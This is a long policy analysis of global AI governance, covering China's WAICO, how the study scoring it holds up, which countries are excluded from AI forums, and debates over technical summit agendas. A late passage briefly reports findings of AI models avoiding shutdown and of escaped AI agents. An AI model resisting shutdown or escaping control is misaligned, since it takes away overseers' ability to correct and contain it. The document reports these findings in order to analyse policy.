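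Premier Li Qiang announced WAICO at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan's six principles are that AI should benefit people, stay safe and under control, and be fair and inclusive, and that governance should respect sovereignty, serve development and keep cooperation open. One of the plan's aims is to close the "global intelligence gap" between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

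Safety is also part of China's programme. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the initiative and the action plan alongside a separate Chinese framework on AI safety, and says these texts provide guidelines that address the risk of losing control of AI. Its contributors include Chinese researchers and companies, as well as some foreign academics.

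For almost a year after Li's speech, no country formally announced that it would join, as Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The Chinese government was stepping up its preparations by mid-June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). A month later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement on a single day.

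### What exists so far

The first 29 signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more signed at the end of July, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica to the five mentioned earlier. That makes 37, so one more country must have joined by November, when China gave the total as 38. Official statements and press reports identify at least these 21:

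| Region | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Asia | Brunei, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Viet Nam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Venezuela |

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Its one-sentence published decision contains none of the treaty's terms. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still talking about preparing WAICO and getting it into operation, 曹 and 孙 reported. WAICO therefore had a treaty, a seat and founding members, but had not started regular work.

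China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair". When it announced the signing, the ministry did not mention a budget, voting rules or how many countries must ratify the agreement. Who controls WAICO will largely depend on these details. If every member has one vote, smaller countries could outvote China, but a host that pays most of the bills would have a lot of influence under almost any voting rule.

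Xi promised some practical help the day after the signing. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. The pledge is China's own rather than part of a WAICO budget, and it is fairly small. If the places were divided equally among the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That would be noticeable in a country the size of Dominica, but hardly in Indonesia or Brazil.

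### How WAICO scores against fourteen other texts and bodies

Guey and colleagues finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the signing. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They coded WAICO and 14 other cases by how countries join, how much formal structure there is and which values take priority.

A case earns one formality point each for having a published charter, permanent staff, its own budget, voting rules and a settled membership. The proposed WAICO scored one out of five. It would probably score at least two now, because it has a founding treaty and a defined set of founding members.

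For values, they used this index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each of the five terms is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much a text emphasizes it, so the total can range from −2 to +3. A separate breadth score runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state, and a development score from 0 to 2 measures emphasis on closing the gap between countries.

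| Text or body | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| OECD AI Principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
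| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

The paper gives only the totals, but some of the component scores can be worked out. The EU's act has the minimum total, so it must have full marks for rights and safety, which are subtracted, and nothing for the other three components. WAICO could reach +2 with full marks for sovereignty, development and openness (3) minus half marks for both rights and safety (1), or with full marks for two of the first three and nothing for the rest. The first combination is closer to the 2025 action plan, which includes safety among its principles.

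The UN bodies score zero because their points for sovereignty, development and openness equal their points for rights and safety. For example, full marks for development, openness, rights and safety, and none for sovereignty, would give 2 − 2 = 0. The OECD Principles score −1 because their points for rights and safety exceed the rest by one. For example, full marks for rights, safety and openness, and none for the other two, would give 1 − 2 = −1.

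A text can therefore score zero and still express values, or score high and still address rights. A text that strongly emphasised all five terms would score +1, because three terms raise the score and only two lower it. This might explain UNESCO's +1.

### Whether the scores hold up

The choice of terms and their equal weights could have produced the ranking. One check averages the terms on each side before subtracting, so the positive side no longer has an advantage. Another drops openness, which overlaps with the separate measure of who may join. The ranges below cover every combination of component scores that gives the published totals.

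| | Published score | Averaging each side | Without openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | +2.0 | +0.50 to +0.67 | +1.0 to +2.0 |
| UN bodies | 0.0 | −0.33 to 0 | −1.0 to 0 |
| OECD AI Principles | −1.0 | −0.67 to −0.50 | −2.0 to −1.0 |

WAICO ranks clearly first either way. The UN bodies rank above the OECD Principles, though the two may tie at −1 if openness is left out. The ranking therefore does not depend much on the weights.

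The individual scores are easier to dispute. The OECD Principles get 0 for development, although the first is about sustainable development and reducing inequalities, and under the last, governments should cooperate with developing countries. A 1 seems fairer, even if the coders' scale measures only the gap between countries, which the OECD text hardly addresses. The 0 for Bletchley is harder to defend, since governments there promised support for closing the "development gap".

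If the coders also gave the OECD Principles no marks for development in the main index, a half mark would raise their score from −1.0 to −0.5, and a full mark would raise it to 0.0, the same as the UN's. Guey and colleagues accept that reasonable readers could score cases differently, and they did not test whether a second coder would reach the same results.

WAICO's score is based on a proposal, in which anything can be promised, while the comparison includes legal texts negotiated over years. The researchers tried to correct for this by reading each body's statement of purpose. The signed treaty is a better source, and WAICO might score lower on it. In the foreign ministry's summary, safety is one of three aims and sovereignty does not appear. However, Guo said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, which supports the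 high mark for development.

WAICO's breadth score of 1 also reflects its stated rules rather than its size. GPAI scores 0.50, although it has 46 member countries and WAICO has 38.

The paper's main finding is that WAICO and China's earlier initiative are the only cases that combine open membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. This finding is weaker than the ranking. UNESCO's Recommendation is also open to all and also gets the top mark for development. Guey and colleagues place it "near the center" at +1.0, but they place the OECD Principles, at −1.0, firmly on the rights and safety side. WAICO's position looks unique only because they set the cutoff somewhere between +1.0 and +1.5, and a half-point change in one score could erase the gap.

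The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. The World AI Cooperation Organization is the only organisation in the sample that exists solely for AI, is meant to be open to every state and makes development its main purpose. The Western texts also give less attention to the gap between countries, even if the two doubtful zeros are raised to 1.

### A rival to the clubs or an open door

Guey and colleagues take the idea of *competitive regime creation*, or building new institutions to contest old ones, from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. For example, a government that dislikes GPAI's human rights condition could help found a body without one instead of lobbying members to drop it.

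China has some reason to be unhappy with the existing forums, since its companies cannot file reports under the Hiroshima process and it has no seat in the network of safety institutes. It may find a new organisation more attractive than asking to join these groups.

China's own account emphasises openness. Guangming Daily argues that developing countries are badly underrepresented in AI governance and that WAICO gives them an institutional way to take part. It contrasts this with "certain countries" that build high digital walls and small technological circles. China therefore promotes WAICO partly by criticising the clubs, which makes the two accounts closer than they first appear.

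Guey and colleagues initially consider competitive regime creation the best way to understand WAICO. They later conclude that the evidence better fits "a caucus with an address", a place where developing countries agree on a common position before they go to larger forums. The second view seems more convincing for now because WAICO has not yet published any rules that could compete with those of other organizations.

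They also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries absent from the Western-led bodies, that it would set no political conditions for joining, and that few members would also belong to GPAI. The evidence so far mostly supports these predictions. None of the 21 identified founders is an OECD member, and only Brazil and Serbia are in GPAI. The ministry's announcement mentions no political test. But these results don't show which account is right, because they would look the same if China's account were correct and rich countries had little use for an organisation about catching up.

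Some governments in the organization also take part in other AI forums. Brunei, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Viet Nam are in the Hiroshima Friends Group, Brazil adheres to the OECD AI Principles, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature. These governments appear to be adding memberships, which puts little burden on them, rather than leaving one group for another.

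The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, 20 days before Li announced WAICO. The statement has the same orientation score as WAICO and the same top mark for development, but a much lower breadth score because BRICS chooses its members.

The statement makes it harder to treat the development agenda as only China's. India and Brazil belong to both BRICS and GPAI, so supporting this agenda evidently does not stop a country from working with Western groups. At least six BRICS members are also founders of WAICO: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and Russia. India is not among the 21 founders named above. If it stayed out, WAICO would lack a country with its own large AI programme and a strong claim to speak for developing countries.

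### WAICO and the United Nations

Chinese officials generally present the UN as the main place for making global AI rules. The World Internet Conference report also argues for a UN-centred system, and in November 2025 it already listed the WAICO proposal among China's contributions. By contrast, China Economic Review, relaying the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system".

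WAICO is legally an independent organisation, so the General Assembly cannot set its budget or give it instructions. Its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include international cooperation and respect for human rights, but this commitment is so broad that it would rarely settle a dispute about AI.

Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. At the opening of the Shanghai conference the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported. His presence gave the new body some legitimacy, though UN member states have not endorsed it. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, who also spoke at the conference, described a bigger role for WAICO than supporting the UN, saying it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of global AI.

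How well WAICO fits with the UN's AI work will depend on what it does. The UN's work has very little money, so WAICO would fill a need if it trained officials and helped poorer countries get computing power. If it wrote its own standards for AI systems, developing countries might have to choose between its texts and the UN's, which give more weight to human rights. If WAICO's members bring a shared proposal to the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, that would be an early sign that they are using the organisation as a caucus within the UN, much as Guey and colleagues expected.

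## Which countries are left out

Supporters of WAICO and of the UN process both complain that the clubs leave out most of the world. The usual evidence is a count in a 2024 report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* counted how many of the 193 UN members belonged to each of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. 118 countries, or 61% of UN members, belonged to none.

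### How the experts counted

The experts counted a country as a party to an initiative if it had endorsed the relevant text. In practice, endorsement meant something different for each initiative.

| Initiative | What made a country a party |
|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Adhering to them |
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | Being in the G20, whose leaders welcomed them |
| GPAI ministerial declaration (2022) | Endorsing it as a GPAI member |
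| Council of Europe AI convention (2022–2024) | Joining the drafting group; signing was not yet possible |
| G7 ministers' statement (2023) | Being in the G7 |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Accepting it as a guest of the summit |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Accepting it as a guest of the ministers' session |

The experts did not count membership of the EU or the African Union by itself. They also left out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts, so a country could be among the 118 and still have adopted the UNESCO Recommendation and the African Union's AI strategy.

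The figure of seven countries in all seven initiatives mostly reflects the inclusion of a G7 statement, which only G7 members could be party to. Two more countries belonged to the other six initiatives. Removing the G7 statement would not change the figure of 118 countries in none of the initiatives, because every G7 country is also in others on the list. Those 118 countries together have somewhat under a third of the world's population, since China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria were each in at least one initiative.

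### The count since Paris and New Delhi

Camelli and de Mooij still used the number in January 2026, writing in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that 118 countries "remain excluded" from international AI initiatives. It was already a little out of date, and the New Delhi summit in February made it much more so.

The update below is an original calculation, not a UN figure. The advisory body did not name the 118, so the first step was to reconstruct the list from what is known of the seven memberships. The reconstruction treats these countries as already involved in 2024:

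- all of the UN's Western European and Others Group, and all of its Eastern European Group except Belarus
- Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay
- China, Cyprus, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates
- Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa

The resulting total for each region matches the advisory body's, though two mistakes within a region could cancel out. The second step was to look for the other 118 countries on the official lists of the Élysée and India's Ministry of External Affairs. Five of them endorsed the Paris statement and 29 endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Morocco endorsed both, so 31 countries endorsed at least one.

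| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven, 2024 | Endorsed Paris or New Delhi | Still in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 (89%) | 9 | 39 (72%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 (81%) | 15 | 29 (54%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 (76%) | 7 | 18 (55%) |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 (4%) | 0 | 1 (4%) |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 193 | 118 (61%) | 31 | 87 (45%) |

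The 87 excluded countries are now a minority of states worldwide, but still a majority in Africa, in Asia-Pacific, and in Latin America and the Caribbean. They include Pakistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Viet Nam, each with about 100 million people or more. At least ten of the 87, including Pakistan and Viet Nam, have since helped found WAICO. Counting WAICO as well would leave at most 77 countries excluded, or 40% of the UN's members.

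The fall in the number of countries left out, from 118 to 87, probably overstates the progress, because nearly all of it comes from the New Delhi declaration, which commits its endorsers to almost nothing. A country's endorsement also shows little about whether its government had a say in the text or has the people and equipment to act on it.

### Being invited

In forums with restricted membership, the host or the existing members decide which countries take part. The British government invited three African countries to the Bletchley Park summit. India included far more countries overall, and about 118 took part in its summit in New Delhi.

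The G7 also brings in guests from other countries. At the leaders' summit in Évian in June 2026, France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions, according to Tabassi and colleagues. The leaders also had a working lunch with technology executives, and France had invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral AI and several start-ups. A large AI company was therefore more likely to get a place at Évian than most governments were.

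Any UN member can attend the Global Dialogue without an invitation, but the right to attend does not guarantee that a country will send a delegation to Geneva. Tabassi and colleagues describe the first Dialogue as a meeting of all 193 member states, but CADE reports 163 delegations, which suggests that about 30 countries did not attend.

Cost is one likely reason, though the attendance figures would look the same if countries lacked interest. A ministry with only one official who follows AI would have struggled to cover the meetings in July 2026. Three overlapped in Geneva: the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, the AI for Good conference from 7 to 10 July, and a longer-running UN forum on the information society from 6 to 10 July. China's AI conference followed in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. An official from Fiji would have needed two long-haul trips within three weeks to attend in both cities,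 and would still have missed some of the overlapping sessions in Geneva.

Before the Dialogue, Camelli and de Mooij recommended online consultations, written submissions and hybrid sessions so that small missions could take part. These measures help with air fares but do less about the missions' shortage of staff to read the drafts.

### Shaping the text

A small group can settle most of a summit statement's wording before most delegates arrive. The preparations for the Paris summit partly illustrate this. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh, an Indian official, and Verdier, a French one, describes a working group they chaired together, made up of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Its job was to map the field and find points of agreement, not to draft the summit statement, but its meetings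 gave those 29 governments seven months to make their priorities known. The summit statement listed 58 countries, so at least half of them had not been in the group.

India's role in Paris also suggests that the Global South has some influence. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits India and the African Union with actively shaping the results, but it also says that a few countries still dominate the agenda and that over 100 have "no meaningful voice in AI governance". That last claim may not be independent evidence, because the ITU is a UN agency with its own forum to promote, and "over 100" may be the advisory body's figure of 118, rounded.

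The advisory body noted that some subjects that were priorities in certain regions rarely appeared on the agendas of the main initiatives. Its examples were the governance of training data, access to computing power, help with building capacity, discrimination against marginalised groups, and the use of AI in war. It attributed the gap to who was missing from the discussions. Later events fit this explanation fairly well for computing power and capacity building, which became central to the summit texts once India had a leading role, but less well for war, which stayed outside the summits' scope however many countries attended.

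Small states have had more influence over the UN process than over any club. El Salvador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, and Saint Kitts and Nevis is co-chairing the second. Barbados hosted the special AI safety summit of November 2026, where Guterres called for a global framework. By the reconstruction above, none of the three was in any of the seven initiatives or endorsed the Paris or New Delhi texts. Chairs have influence over the process, though not control, because they can decide whom to consult and what to put in a summary.

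In practice, most delegations are limited by time. Camelli and de Mooij advised against negotiating a detailed text at the first Dialogue because many missions could not handle the work. If a universal forum begins serious drafting, the governments with the most lawyers will have an advantage there too.

Some critics want the Global South to do more than help with the drafting. Before the Dialogue, two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, used their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) to call for an approach to AI led by the Global South. The UN's technology envoy, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, said more mildly that AI is too important for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

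### Being able to use the result

Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN's Scientific Panel, told the Geneva meeting that the uneven spread of infrastructure and frontier models leaves countries of the Global South without enough capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards. Song added that AI agents have widened this gap, while open-source models give these countries something they can adapt to local needs. Song also praised China's training programmes, as Xinhua reported in Chinese, so the speech was partly promotional, but its account of the gap is close to the one in the Panel's report.

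A health ministry might accept a principle that hospitals should use only well-tested AI. If nobody in the country can test a diagnostic model on local patients, the ministry has to rely on the supplier's claims or go without the model, even if the country helped write the principle.

Computing power is even more concentrated than membership. According to ITU figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have no such centre. Since only 118 countries were outside the seven initiatives, around 30 or more of the countries in at least one initiative must also lack a centre.

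Weak institutions are a separate problem from a lack of equipment. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research group based in South Africa, compared how 135 countries protect people's rights as AI spreads, using data up to September 2025. According to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, more countries now have AI strategies and laws, but many lack the staff, enforcement tools and public accountability to make them work.

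Officials from Latin America and the Caribbean raised the issue of skills at a side event in Geneva. The G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) reports that delegates from the Cayman Islands said that when AI companies arrive, the jobs go to outsiders because local people lack the training. Participants asked for monitoring, policy dialogue and training, and for a collective regional voice in global talks. The Cayman Islands are a British territory and not a UN member, so the count of 193 does not include them.

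Inviting more countries would do little to solve these problems. A forum with limited membership could in principle help more than a universal one if its members paid for testing laboratories or computing time abroad. A seat at the UN is worth little to a government that gets no practical help from it. So far, neither kind of forum has provided much money.

### The case for clubs

Defenders of clubs can use the same concentration of AI development that worries critics to argue for small forums. If a handful of companies in two countries build most advanced models, an agreement among the governments concerned would cover most of the danger, and including 150 others would mainly slow it down. Camelli and de Mooij, who want the UN to lead, grant that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards. The advisory body called selectivity "understandable at an early stage",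 while governments are still experimenting, but argued that wide representation matters more as the field matures.

The record mostly supports the argument that forums with fewer members act faster. The OECD adopted its text about eight months after its expert group first met, while the UN took six years to get from a roadmap to a working Scientific Panel. But a small membership does not guarantee speed, since countries have been slow to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty.

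The argument that a forum can be small because few countries build advanced AI cannot justify the membership of the OECD or the G7, which choose members by shared values and wealth. China produced about a third of the notable AI models of 2025 but belongs to neither group, while the OECD includes Costa Rica, Iceland and Luxembourg, which are not known for frontier models. The argument fits the Bletchley summit much better, because Britain invited China.

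The G7 agreed on its code of conduct without China, so the code reaches only some of the leading developers. China's absence may be what made agreement possible, and like-minded countries have good reason to cooperate. But Chatham House points out that many countries have to choose between closed American systems and open Chinese ones. Chinese companies cannot join the code's reporting system, so a Kenyan bank that picks a Chinese model gets no benefit from the code.

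Small groups of countries can also protect people outside the group. If British testers find that a new model helps users make a nerve agent, and the company fixes the fault before release, people in every country are safer. This works best for dangers that are the same everywhere, and less well for problems the testers are unlikely to notice, such as safeguards that fail in a language none of them speaks. The network of safety institutes found weaker safeguards in languages other than English partly because its tests included languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu.

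The advisory body noted that a given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems get more expensive. A group made up only of AI builders may therefore control the most advanced systems for years, but many more countries and companies will soon have the abilities that worry the group today. The experts argued that any red line, such as a ban on some use of AI, would be enforceable only with worldwide acceptance and monitoring. On this view, the group's limits would stop working once the abilities spread.

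### Whether clubs widen later

The complaint about exclusion is much weaker if clubs only need to start small and can expand later. The evidence on whether they expand is mixed, but clubs have grown faster where membership means less.

The OECD Principles had 42 adherents in 2019 and have 48 now, seven years later. GPAI members have an equal vote on joint work. In a declaration under India's chairmanship, GPAI promised to seek a diverse membership, "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries", according to the ITU. Since GPAI merged with the OECD's work in July 2024, its only new members have been Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income countries. The summits and the Hiroshima Friends Group have gained countries much faster, but participating countries commit to very little.

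The advisory body had acknowledged that the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's convention are open to newcomers, but doubted that this would make them representative quickly enough to keep up with AI.

How much it matters morally that a country is left out of a forum with limited membership depends on what the forum's text does. A non-binding declaration imposes nothing on Ghana, which has little reason to complain about promises other countries make to each other. Ghana has a much stronger complaint when a forum's standards determine which products reach Ghanaian users, what those products will not do and what a Ghanaian start-up must prove before it can sell abroad, because Ghanaians then live under rules that their government had no part in making. Most of these forums' texts on AI are still closer to non-binding declarations, so the concern about legitimacy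 rests partly on a prediction about what they will become.

### The same test for the UN

The UN is clearly representative, but it does badly at securing agreement from the countries with the most AI computing power. If leaving out China weakens the G7, a UN agreement without the United States would be weaker still, because the United States has five times China's share of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

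The United States is free to attend, but its vote against the Panel's membership suggests it has little interest in doing more. China publicly supports the UN process, but nobody has yet asked it to accept a UN rule that would put any burden on its own developers.

Being excluded from a forum is a different problem from refusing to join one. Ghana could not have come to Bletchley Park without an invitation, but the United States can join a UN discussion whenever it likes, so its absence makes the process less effective rather than unfair. Even a fair agreement would not protect the countries that signed it if it left out most of the world's frontier AI.

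Meanwhile, the American government puts more effort into its own group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tabassi and colleagues count 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Three of the ten newest partners, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama, are among the 118 countries left out. They may value a place in the supply chain more than a chance to speak in Geneva.

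UN agencies also run invitation-only groups. In July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Namibia was in none of the seven initiatives and endorsed neither summit text, but its leader now has direct access to executives at companies that sell AI chips, which most of the 193 governments lack.

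Even the Dialogue, which is open to all member states, is not permanent. Participants in the discussion that Tabassi and colleagues summarise noted that the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in May 2027. Several of them saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. If member states do not extend the Dialogue, countries outside groups such as the OECD will again depend on hosts to invite them.

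## Whether the agenda is too technical

Critics say that officials in the AI forums treat AI as a technical matter of testing models, setting risk thresholds and writing standards. They argue that these officials neglect labour, discrimination, the concentration of power in a few companies, access to computing and the use of AI in war.

### Who makes the criticism

More than 100 civil society organisations made an early version of this complaint in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (2023) reports that the signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity" and said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, quotes the letter's objection to "speculation about the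 remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. Kate Bell of Britain's Trades Union Congress, which helped coordinate the letter, pointed out that AI already influences who gets hired and fired.

The AI Now Institute's *Road To Summit Launch Essay* (2026) applies the argument to the whole summit series. The institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, says the formal pledges cover "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and contain much less on labour, competition and children's safety online. It also worries that voluntary pledges create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before.

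Critics of the New Delhi summit said it neglected many of the same subjects, though a focus on testing could hardly explain the neglect. *India AI Summit*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), objects that the agenda did not examine AI "as a system of power", and raises concerns about job losses and algorithmic bias. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) complains that talk of sovereignty and innovation feeds a race for power and economic growth. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital-rights group, criticised a charter from the summit for putting capacity-building first without considering its effects on workers, rights or the environment.

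The word "technical" therefore covers two complaints, one about which problems a forum takes up and one about how it handles them. Testing whether a hiring tool rejects too many women is technical work on a present harm, while negotiating a treaty to ban superintelligence would be almost entirely political work on a future danger. The 2023 letter was mainly about the choice of problems and who took part.

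### What the texts cover

The table shows how six texts cover seven subjects. "Action" means the text includes a specific measure for someone to carry out, even a voluntary one. "Mentioned" means the subject appears only as a value, an aim or an example.

| Subject | OECD AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | G7 code of conduct | Bletchley Declaration | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
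|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Absent | Absent | Action: test for help with weapons and for self-copying | Action: joint research on frontier safety | Absent | Absent |
| Human rights | Action: human oversight; information for people who challenge a result | Action: no social scoring or mass surveillance | Action: test for bias | Mentioned: rights need protection | Mentioned: human rights and gender equality | Absent |
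| Labour | Action: training and social protection for displaced workers | Action: labour market studies and retraining | Mentioned: digital training for workers | Mentioned: employment as an area that already uses AI | Action: centres to study AI's effect on jobs | Mentioned: skills |
| Development and access | Mentioned: access to data and computing | Action: readiness assessment for governments | Mentioned: UN development goals | Mentioned: the "development gap" | Action: platform for public interest AI | Action: voluntary charter on access |
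| Environment | Mentioned: protecting nature | Action: assess AI's carbon footprint | Mentioned: AI that helps with climate change | Mentioned: uses in clean energy and climate | Action: observatory on AI's energy use | Mentioned: energy efficiency |
| Market power | Mentioned: encourage competition | Mentioned: prevent abuse by dominant firms | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: avoid "market concentration" | Absent |
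| Military use | Absent | Mentioned: no life-and-death decisions by machines | Absent | Absent | Absent: a footnote excludes it | Absent |

The OECD Principles are mostly about values and public policy, so the criticism that the agenda is too technical does not fit them. They call on AI actors to respect "internationally recognised labour rights" and on governments to use social dialogue, meaning talks with employers and unions, to make the transition fair for workers. The mainly technical parts are principle 1.4 on safety, the rule on traceable records in 1.5, and the clauses on standards and statistics in 2.5. A separate problem is that the Principles are vague and nobody enforces them.

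The G7 code fits the criticism better, because most of its 11 actions are about testing, disclosure and security. The safety institutes fit it best, because their staff measure whether models help with cyberattacks or weapons. But the institutes have no say over wages or company mergers, so it makes little sense to blame them for neglecting those issues. The fairer objection is to governments' priorities, since ten governments built a network to test models and none of the six texts creates anything similar for market power.

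Scientific work can be broad, however. In a single report, the UN's Scientific Panel warned about safety tests and also wrote about jobs, neglected languages and the ownership of computing power.

The New Delhi Declaration is the hardest text for the critics to explain, because dropping severe risks evidently did not make room in it for rights or corporate power. It has the least about testing of the three summit texts, yet it omits four of the seven subjects, compared with two each for the Bletchley and Paris texts. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* found a similar pattern in the summit's programme. In a rough keyword check, words such as "innovation" and "growth" appeared throughout, while "bias", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main sessions.

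A better explanation may be that host governments want investment. According to BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, the Indian government wants $200 billion of investment in AI infrastructure by 2028, and OpenAI agreed a 100-megawatt computing project with the Indian company Tata. A government courting AI companies has little reason to put their market power on the agenda. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) notes that critics accused the summit of corporate capture and of physically excluding civil society, despite a recorded attendance of 600,000.

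### The opposite criticism

Many people who work on AI safety think the later summits were not technical enough. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before the New Delhi meeting, predicted that such a broad agenda would produce few concrete results. It contrasted New Delhi with Bletchley, where governments named loss of control as a concern, and Seoul, where more specific steps followed.

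They argue that other bodies already worked on skills, jobs and access, so a summit that drops catastrophic risk may leave governments with nowhere else to discuss it. BOOM quotes one complaint that risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" came up in the corridors in New Delhi but were missing from the official result.

Some of the safety discussion moved to side events. Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation, risks* describes a full-day programme for about 250 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Such an event can spread ideas but cannot commit a government to anything.

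Others welcomed the change. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also describes a move from safety to adoption and development. It suggests that the United States may support voluntary cooperation of this kind even though it opposes formal global governance. That could be an advantage, because the United States hosts most of the leading developers, and an agreement without it would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

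By 2026, "theoretical" was already a poor description of these risks, given the Scientific Panel's findings on models that avoid shutdown and the OECD's reference to escaped AI agents. The 2023 letter could reasonably treat such dangers as remote, but three years later the contrast between present harms and future risks is much less clear. Nobody has shown, however, that an escaped agent has caused harm on the scale the Bletchley governments feared.

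The claim that no other forum deals with severe risks has also weakened. It was fairly accurate after the 2025 Paris summit, but since then the Scientific Panel has warned about inadequate safeguards, and the signatories of the 2026 Paris Call have made promises about shutdown and loss of control. These steps don't replace a text on catastrophic risk that both the American and Chinese governments accept, which only the Bletchley summit has produced.

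The summits' declarations were never very technical. The Bletchley text contains no threshold, test method or safety standard. The detailed work took place in the safety institutes, the Safety Report and the companies' frameworks. Safety researchers mainly lost political attention. This is serious because testers can find that a model is dangerous but usually cannot stop its release.

The two criticisms overlap, since AI Now and many safety researchers both want enforceable regulation. An independent auditor with proper access to a model, for example, could check it for discrimination as well as for help with making nerve agents. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, calls Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair" but says it came closest to concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies. The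 New Delhi text disappointed both groups, and Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports criticism that it was too generic to protect the public.

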